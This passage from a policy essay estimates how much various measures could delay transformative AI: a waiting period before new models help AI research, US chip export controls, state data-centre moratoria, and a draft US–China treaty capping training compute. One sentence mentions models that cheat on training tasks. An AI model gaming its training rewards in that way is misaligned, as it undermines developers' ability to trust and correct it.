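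METR's result is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that computation accounts for about 90% of the growth in capability. If AI assistance caused most of the doubling, either it has multiplied research labour many times over or labour matters more than they estimated. In the second case, persuading researchers to leave the field would delay transformative AI by more than their estimate implies.

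Some of the acceleration credited to AI assistance may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. It also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

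Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean Congress has to decide on a speed limit without seeing the best evidence for one.

### From 14 days to 90

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every *C* days, and all work on the next one stops during a wait of *W* days. Each cycle then takes *C + W* days, and the pace falls to *C / (C + W)* of what it was. If *C* is four months, a 14-day wait cuts the pace to about 90%, 60 days to 67% and 90 days to 57%.

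Four months may be too long an estimate of the gap between new models. METR's report mentions three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Taking the middle of each period, the company finished one about every 38 days. Its public releases were further apart, at an average of 77 days, with Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Training dates are the better guide because the 14-day wait starts when training ends. However, some of these models may not have advanced the frontier, and the rule would not cover those.

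| Days between models | Pace with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (assumed) | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 77 (public releases) | 85% | 56% | 46% |
| 38 (internal models) | 73% | 39% | 30% |

These are the largest effects the rule could have. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which was their best until the new one finished. Companies can also pretrain one model while testing another. With a new model every 38 days and a 90-day wait, two more would finish training before the first was allowed to help with capability research.

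A more realistic estimate assumes the rule makes a company's AI assistants *W* days older than they would otherwise be. Suppose that Anthropic's pace rose evenly from 1 to 2 over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the increase, or 0.8. A 60-day wait would lower the current pace of 2 by 0.8 × 60/365, or about 0.13. This 6.6% reduction is equivalent to losing 24 days of progress a year. The loss would be between five and six days a year for a 14-day wait and about 36 for a 90-day wait.

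The 24 days for the 60-day wait are only a fifth of the 122 days a year that the four-month row implies. Even 24 days may be too high, since a company can fill the wait with safety tests it would have run on a new model anyway. Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and a long hold of that kind could set back its research more than the 14 days do.

The wait would slow progress more if the loop sped up. In the example where each cycle is a fifth shorter than the last, a 60-day wait could cut the pace of the first generation to 67% of what it would otherwise be, and that of the tenth to 21%. Work with older models during the wait would make both slowdowns smaller. The rule would have its greatest effect in the last stretch before transformative AI, when Larsen and his co-authors thought extra time was most valuable. No new decision to slow down would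 be needed at that point unless someone repealed the rule or claimed an exemption.

Only Anthropic currently observes the 14-day waiting period, so the wait delays the frontier only when Anthropic is in the lead. A federal law would also apply to its American rivals.

### What a law could stop

The speed limit is the fourth of five principles that Amodei proposes for federal legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally.
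2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, with power to block a release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A new frontier model could not help build more capable ones for 60 to 90 days.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

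Only the fifth principle would directly stop a training run, much as the thresholds that Pachocki proposed for companies would. The first could delay a run until the company finished its assessment, but a well-prepared company would lose little time. Mowshowitz supports such assessments but doubts that any wording of the requirement could keep an unwilling company from gaming it. The second principle would delay releases, and the third would mainly help enforce the others.

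The power to block training is a recent addition. Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulation modeled on that of aircraft, with power to block or reverse the deployment of unsafe models. He thought stricter measures might become necessary later, but did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October, and that leaked that month, was weaker than the November principles. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model under the bill, and it would have needed to show an imminent danger of damage above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people. The November essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

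Laws already enacted do much less to delay training. Amodei describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency legislation. He wanted such laws to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. A developer can do all of this without postponing a training run.

California's law could cause a delay indirectly, because it penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework included a promise to stop training, the state could enforce that promise. But the developer writes the framework and may revise it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in the policy need not appear in the document the state enforces.

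The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. These powers mainly affect releases. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also covers development, because companies that sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Of the four laws, this one is the most likely to delay a training run, but signing the code is voluntary and each company decides what risk is acceptable. No training run is known to have started late because of any of these laws.

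### Who checks the 14 days?

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei's essay does not say anyone will check the wait or publish a log of what the new model did. Even in good faith, it is hard to separate safety work from work that makes models more capable. For example, a new model might help researchers find training tasks on which AI systems can cheat. Removing those tasks makes the next model more honest, but probably also more capable, because training no longer rewards it for cheating. If the company classes all such work as safety, the rule might hardly slow its progress.

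Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. METR employees already work inside Anthropic and could at least verify which computing jobs used the new model during the 14 days. Judging the purpose of each job would take longer, so a law might work better if it listed the permitted uses instead of exempting safety work in general.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the plan as a whole lets the largest companies write the rules and shut others out. He has a point about testing and embedded evaluators, which take up a much larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. But the waiting period would probably help smaller developers. Amodei's law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so a smaller one could use its newest model at once and catch up while the leaders waited. If the leaders are only a few months apart,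 the definition of "near the frontier" would matter a great deal to them.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei conceded in his earlier essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he wanted safeguards against political favouritism. A fixed wait is less vulnerable to these problems than a power to block training, because nobody has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, though officials would still decide which models count as frontier models. The agency's power to extend the wait carries more risk, since an extension without a time limit could become a ban on using the model for research. But that power would also be the only way to get more than 90 days if a model turned out to be hard to understand.

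An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who trail by about seven months on average. On the more realistic estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back 24 to 36 days a year, using up that lead in six to nine years. If the wait had its maximum effect at a four-month cycle, the lead would last only 16 to 21 months. Both calculations assume that Chinese developers keep to their present speed. The objection that the rule would help China is therefore stronger the more the rule slows American companies.

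In response, Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers at the same time. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills on chips and chip-making equipment and wants to stop China from using foreign data centres remotely. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions anyway.

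Other critics find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites AI safety experts who argue that the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a full pause. A waiting period could not replace one, because it eventually lets every generation of models go ahead, whether or not anyone has learned to control them.

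The law might also come too late. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and AI research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and in September President Trump dismissed the call to pace the frontier. If the extrapolation is roughly right and Congress does take several years, AI systems could be doing nearly all of the research before any developer is legally required to wait.

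## Limits on chips and data centres

Governments sometimes restrict computing power for reasons that have little to do with buying time. The United States keeps its best AI chips from China mainly to hold back a military and economic rival. In August 2026, Texas stopped approving new grid connections for data centres because its governor was worried about the state's electricity and water. Either measure could still delay transformative AI if it slows frontier developers.

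### Four years of export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, has tightened its rules on AI chips, loosened them and tightened them again. The law firm Morrison Foerster traces most of this history in its briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS begins to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China |
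| October 2023 | BIS bars sales through third countries to companies based in China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres |

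After the 2023 rule, Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips through third countries, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they could apparently still rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's largest importers of AI chips.

The November rule closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 such chips would do about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three months. That is roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, so the threshold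 is low enough to hinder serious training. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting a run between sites. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to see any effect. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

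### What China can buy and make

On paper, approved Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest chips. Washington has cleared ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25% tariff, independent testing in the United States and a limit on exports to China of half the quantity that American customers receive.

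Few of these chips have reached Chinese developers. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports in March that China would let them in, but in November about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

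If one developer used all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong for a three-month run, again at 40% of their maximum speed, it could do about 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That is more than three times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest American runs of 2025. In this case, Beijing was holding Chinese developers back more than Washington was, because it wants them to use Chinese processors.

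The best-known of those processors come from Huawei, which relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Neither company can easily catch up with Nvidia, since the Dutch government doesn't let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, sell them to China. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Chinese companies can therefore design competitive chips more easily than they can make them in large numbers.

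### How much of the lag comes from the controls?

Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Newer estimates disagree about individual models. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, while DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months. CAISI's estimate may be less vulnerable to training aimed at popular tests, because it also used private tests, on which the model did worse than DeepSeek's report suggested. But CAISI's finding that the gap is widening is doubtful. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows the gap holding steady.

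Percentages can make American and Chinese models look closer than they are. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models in Stanford University's AI Index, but a small difference in scores can take months to close. Results also depend on who picks the tests. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, on 12 of them.

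In Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes China's lag as evidence that export controls are working. The lag alone doesn't prove this, because American companies also started earlier and have more money. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show how far behind China was before them.

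The growth rates used earlier give a rough idea of how much delay the controls could have caused. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a developer with half the leader's computation and equally good methods is about three months behind, and one with a fifth is about seven months behind. The controls could therefore explain the whole average lag of seven months, but only if Chinese developers would otherwise have had about five times as much computation and drawn level with the leader. If the controls halved their computation, they account for about three of the seven months.

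The true shortage of computation may be larger than fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much computation as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. A developer with a 16-fold shortage would be about a year behind if its methods were only as good as the leader's. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored close to what OpenAI's o3 had scored seven months earlier, so better methods or copying seem to have made up about five months of that gap.

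This is the usual objection from efficiency, which DeepSeek's cheap models made well known. But a developer with efficient methods could do more with additional chips, so efficiency makes the controls' effect harder to see without making them useless. Copying is different because more chips would not replace a leader to copy from. The White House has accused foreign groups, mostly Chinese, of extracting knowledge from American models on a large scale.

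Smuggling weakens the controls. Researchers recently reported numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The patterns don't show how many chips a developer had, or whether it smuggled them in or rented them abroad. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei supports, would make exporters check where their chips end up. Mowshowitz also supports all three, though he has not studied them in full.

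Controls may also speed up Chinese chip-making by guaranteeing Huawei its customers. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a version of this argument when he lobbied for permission to sell the H200. The argument has weakened since then, because Beijing turned most of the chips away even when Washington allowed them, so it seems determined to build its own industry whatever the United States does. A cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so if transformative AI arrives within five years, the controls may have most of their effect before Chinese factories can make up for them. If it takes fifteen, the controls could leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had.

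### Who would use a longer lead?

Suppose the controls do set Chinese developers back by several months. Like a lead gained through secrecy, this doesn't by itself delay transformative AI. The argument for counting export controls as a way to buy time has three steps:

1. With fewer chips, Chinese developers fall further behind.
2. American developers can then wait longer before a Chinese company overtakes them.
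3. They do wait, and use the time to make their systems safer.

Amodei made this case in early 2025, in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it might spend six months of that lead on safety and still be first. If the two countries were level, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China would jump ahead if only the United States slowed down. He saw controls as the best way to avoid this problem, but admitted that the attempt might be futile.

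A six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would reduce the average lead of seven months to one month. The controls would have to slow China much more before his original plan left a comfortable margin.

The third step has hardly happened. Anthropic did postpone a training run, but its closest competitors are American, so the US lead over China did not determine how long it could wait. That lead becomes the limit only when all American developers slow down together, which no law or agreement yet requires. The controls have therefore probably not delayed transformative AI so far, though they may make a later slowdown possible.

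These limits may even have brought transformative AI slightly closer. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* gives Nvidia's revenue forecast for the current quarter as $130 billion, equivalent to $520 billion a year. If the chips meant for China went to Nvidia's other customers, those customers could receive 9 to 14% more. With a proportional share of the increase, frontier developers would reach a given level of effective compute 12 to 17 days sooner. An American pause of three weeks would more than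 make up for this.

A longer lead could make that decision easier or harder. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took Kimi K3's success as a reason not to slow American companies with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A wider gap would weaken his argument. But a government that has spent years building a lead may be reluctant to give any of it up, and controls create resentment between the two countries that would have to agree on a joint limit. China's commerce ministry has already promised countermeasures against the November rule.

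### The Texas pause

Texas is more directly connected to the frontier because American companies build some of their largest data centres there. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and regulators stopped approving new connections until the audit was finished. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set less than two weeks earlier, was 91 gigawatts, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

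The order covered data centres of every size and purpose, including those that mine cryptocurrency. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two likely exemptions. About 50 counties, including El Paso County, are outside ERCOT's region, and a data centre that generates all its own power on site doesn't need ERCOT's approval. The order also postponed ERCOT's first joint study of large projects (75 megawatts or more).

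In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too. This second freeze lasted eight weeks and ended on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. Campaign groups found that the agency was clearing some permits during the freeze anyway. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

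By early December, ERCOT had not reported how much capacity the pause had stopped. The 474 gigawatts are a poor guide, because companies can file several requests for one project. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". But even a tenth of the data centres' share would be about 43 gigawatts. That is about 70 times the capacity of the first six buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, which serves OpenAI. Oracle reported on 10 September that it had delivered those six buildings, and Epoch AI thinks the last two opened around 1 November, so the pause had evidently not stopped work that was already well advanced.

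It is also unclear how many projects moved to other states. Some could stay in Texas because they didn't need the grid. Kern found that the projects still going ahead tended to have their own power, such as a Microsoft data centre that a Chevron plant will supply without a grid connection. If a pause mainly makes developers buy gas turbines, it raises their costs and adds local pollution but may hardly reduce their computing power.

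A generous assumption is that Texas would have supplied a fifth of all new frontier computing power and that the pause delays all of it by four and a half months, roughly the time from Abbott's order to the commission's meeting on 17 December. With computing power growing 5x a year, frontier developers would have about 9% less of it for a while, equivalent to a delay of 13 days. If half the projects use their own power or move elsewhere, the delay is about six days. It would begin only when the affected data centres were due to open, perhaps years from now, and could disappear once they opened. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT was already planning to audit several projects, so part of the delay might have happened without Abbott's order.

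A longer moratorium may follow. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws. Texas legislators normally meet for 140 days every other year, so her moratorium could end by June 2027. If they fail to agree and nobody calls a special session, it could continue into 2029.

New York began a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. A halt in one state can delay a project already under way there, but developers can build the next one elsewhere. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, which Congress has not adopted. Unlike the Texas order, his proposal was intended partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI.

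### Shortages and deliberate limits

Unplanned shortages have slowed the growth of computation more than these measures have. SK Hynix, one of three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 production. Large gas turbines can take years to arrive, which limits how many data centres can generate their own power. The supply of AI chips is also likely to slow the largest companies' growth in computation toward 2.5x a year.

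The table shows the effect of slower growth in computation if transformative AI were five years away at the current rate of 5x a year. In the middle column, methods keep improving 3x a year. The last column follows Whitfill and colleagues, who assume that this improvement slows in proportion to growth in computation.

| Yearly growth in computation | Delay if methods keep improving | Delay if methods slow down too |
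|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2.5x | 21 months | 45 months |

My Texas example is equivalent to the first row applied for a single year, followed by a recovery. Neither the export controls nor any data-centre moratorium in force has measurably reduced growth at the frontier. Nvidia raised its sales forecast for next year the day after BIS announced its new rule.

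A permanent national moratorium would cause a far longer delay. In one scenario, companies spend the next two years finishing the data centres they are building, and then the total power available to them stops growing. At that point, transformative AI would be three years away at the old pace of progress. If new chips do 40% more computation per watt each year, companies could still increase their computation by replacing old chips, and transformative AI would arrive about 2.7 years late. If computation itself stopped growing, the delay would be 4.4 years.

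American companies could avoid much of the effect of a national moratorium by building data centres abroad. The November rule requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying companies based in the United States. Chinese developers are seven months behind, so if they kept their present speed, a moratorium could delay transformative AI by at most that long. Stricter chip controls could raise that limit by slowing them down, so under a policy such as a national moratorium, the controls would finally help buy time.

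## An international cap on training compute

A delay much longer than China's seven-month lag requires China's participation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement that the United States and China could sign. The two would lead a coalition, open to other countries, that stops everyone from developing superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone can do it safely. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the draft soon, and they call its numbers best guesses.

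### The terms

The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

- Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they must submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is illegal.
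- For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training is illegal above 10<sup>23</sup>.

By mid-2025, there were already 50 to 100 models above the cap. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the cap allows, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is 500 times the cap. People could go on using existing models, and governments could not recall the ones that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can tell in advance how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

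Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each government would have 120 days to bring these chips into declared sites and submit a register of their type, number and location. It would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but would need approval to move them. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them accurately. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

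If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request an inspection, and the accused country would have to grant access within 24 hours. However, the request would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, and each country could keep watching the other by satellite and other remote means.

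Scher and colleagues think that without enforcement against countries that refuse to join, one of them would probably catch up with the present frontier in a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres by military force. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the attacked country would not have made that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

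A member could leave on 12 months' notice if it first gave up its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This condition would be difficult to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Why chips make enforcement possible

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three factories can make most of the AI chips in use, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. Taiwan couldn't easily sign the agreement, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

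Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Sales records would lead to many of them, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. The authors are unsure whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors don't need to find every chip, though. At the assumed speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days but would need 16 years to match Grok 4's training run. Even 10,000 chips would need about 19 months. Retraining an existing model is easier to hide. Sixteen chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could pass the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about ten weeks, so a small group could illegally improve a model it had downloaded.

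### How better methods erode the cap

The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips needs 16 years only with today's methods. With methods 100 times as efficient, it would need about two months. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, a capped run matches one that is *g* times larger after

*log g / log a* years.

The table gives this time for runs 10, 100 and 500 times the size of the cap. The last column estimates the delay to transformative AI if it was five years away, compute was growing 5x a year and the largest run so far was 500 times the cap. This estimate is the time needed to match that run plus the delay calculated earlier for the compute freeze.

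| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to match a run 10 times the cap | 100 times | 500 times | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 20.6 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 13.0 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 50x | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

Carlsmith does a similar calculation for a rogue developer catching up with a leader that has paused. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The largest training runs today probably use much more computation than Grok 4's did. If they have grown 5x a year since mid-2025, they are about 5,000 times the cap, and a capped run would take nearly eight years to match them at 3x a year.

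Governments could respond by lowering the cap as algorithms improve. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that an international agency have the power to do this. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, the cap would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations within five years, and 16 H100s can do that many in three days. The number of chips people may keep unmonitored would have to shrink equally fast, from 16 to one in two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

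They therefore want to restrict research as well, though they call this "normally a bad idea". Steady improvement of 3x a year would at least give warning that the cap was failing, but a single discovery might make it fail without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at 3x a year.

The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading training across many small sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. National agencies would punish violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about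 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could follow what many of them are doing.

Even if restrictions were only partly effective and halved the speed at which methods improve, from 3x to about 1.7x a year, the 13-year delay in the table would become 31 years. Methods might improve more slowly even without a ban, because experiments would be smaller, as the freeze example showed.

Carlsmith is much less confident that one country could verify that another has stopped its research. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while belonging to the treaty that banned it, and the equipment needed for research on algorithms is even easier to hide. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out a secret project would itself be frightening. If each country assumes that the other is continuing in secret, both have a reason to continue, which also makes the limits on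 chips less stable. He still thinks that a large, committed coalition could use controls on computing power to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially a fair amount longer. This estimate is more believable than 31 years, which assumes that the agreement survives for decades.

The draft may also be out of date in one important respect. Scher and colleagues wrote that controlling training was enough because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. METR has since attributed about 80% of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to the company's use of AI. The draft would leave existing models in use, and some of them could help a secret research project. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments will have to control what models are used for as well as how developers train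 them, which is harder and might prove impossible.

### What happens when the cap ends

Critics of a pause worry about an overhang. Chip production and research would continue while large training runs were illegal. When the pause ended, developers would use all the accumulated chips and ideas at once, and several years of progress would arrive together.

Suppose a pause lasts five years, the computing power available for training grows 2.5x a year, as chip sales do now, and methods improve 3x a year. Developers would finish the pause with about 24,000 times as much effective compute as they started with. Effective compute usually grows 15x a year, so that is 3.7 years of progress, and only 1.3 years of the delay would remain once they had used it. If the stock of computing power stayed constant instead, three years would remain. If research restrictions also halved the improvement in methods,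 four years would remain.

Apart from the lost time, there is Carlsmith's worry that built-up progress could reach a civilisation that has had no chance to adapt to it. People might learn more about living with advanced AI from five years of gradual change than from five years of little change followed by a jump.

A cap on chip production would address part of this. Under the draft, the United States and China could jointly limit how many AI chips factories make each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. The stated purpose is to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement, but the limit would also shrink an overhang. It is optional, though, and chip factory owners would lobby against it. Demand might fall anyway if nobody could train large models, but companies would still buy chips to run existing models.

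Governments could also lift the cap in steps. Carlsmith prefers safety standards that developers must meet before each new level, with regulators weighing the benefits and harms of further delay. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Raising the cap gradually keeps developers from using their stored chips all at once. It does less to limit the effect of stored ideas, which can make a training run of any size more capable. It also requires the agreement to survive until the last step, because a sudden collapse would let developers race again with all their stored chips and ideas.

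Even a small chance of success would be worth a lot. If campaigners raised the probability of an agreement with a four-year net delay by one percentage point, the expected delay would increase by about 15 days. But the same effort could do more harm than good if the agreement was likely to collapse early or give the wrong people too much power.

### Who decides when to stop?

Carlsmith's most prominent worry about slowing AI is that it could dangerously concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can forbid a project without controlling the technology, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries would have difficulty finding a neutral body they both trust. This creates pressure to merge AI development into one international project, or to let one country impose limits through military superiority. In either case, whoever enforces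 the limits could also control the most powerful AI.

The draft reduces this danger by having its technical body inspect models rather than build them. But the United States and China would each have a veto over that body and receive all its information. Other members would have neither right unless those two countries admitted them to the executive council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse because, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it.

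Carlsmith accepts that unrestrained development concentrates power too. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, under which the powers expire unless governments renew them. The draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years but has no expiry date. A fixed term would guard better against abuse, but it would also give a country that wanted to resume the race a date to prepare for.

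Authoritarian countries might also gain from a cap. The draft concedes that a cap would give up America's technological lead, and Carlsmith thinks people who write about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this kind of trade-off. Freezing every country where it is would preserve the lead only until someone wanted permission to go further. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to reveal its most valuable methods to an international body with Chinese staff. American officials would expect these methods to reach Beijing and speed up any secret project there. Domestic regulators avoid most of this problem because they can keep one company's secrets from another.

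Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose the most. They could forbid all further development, which would protect the secrets but leave no way to approve a safe model. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems might one day check a safety case without revealing its contents to people, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

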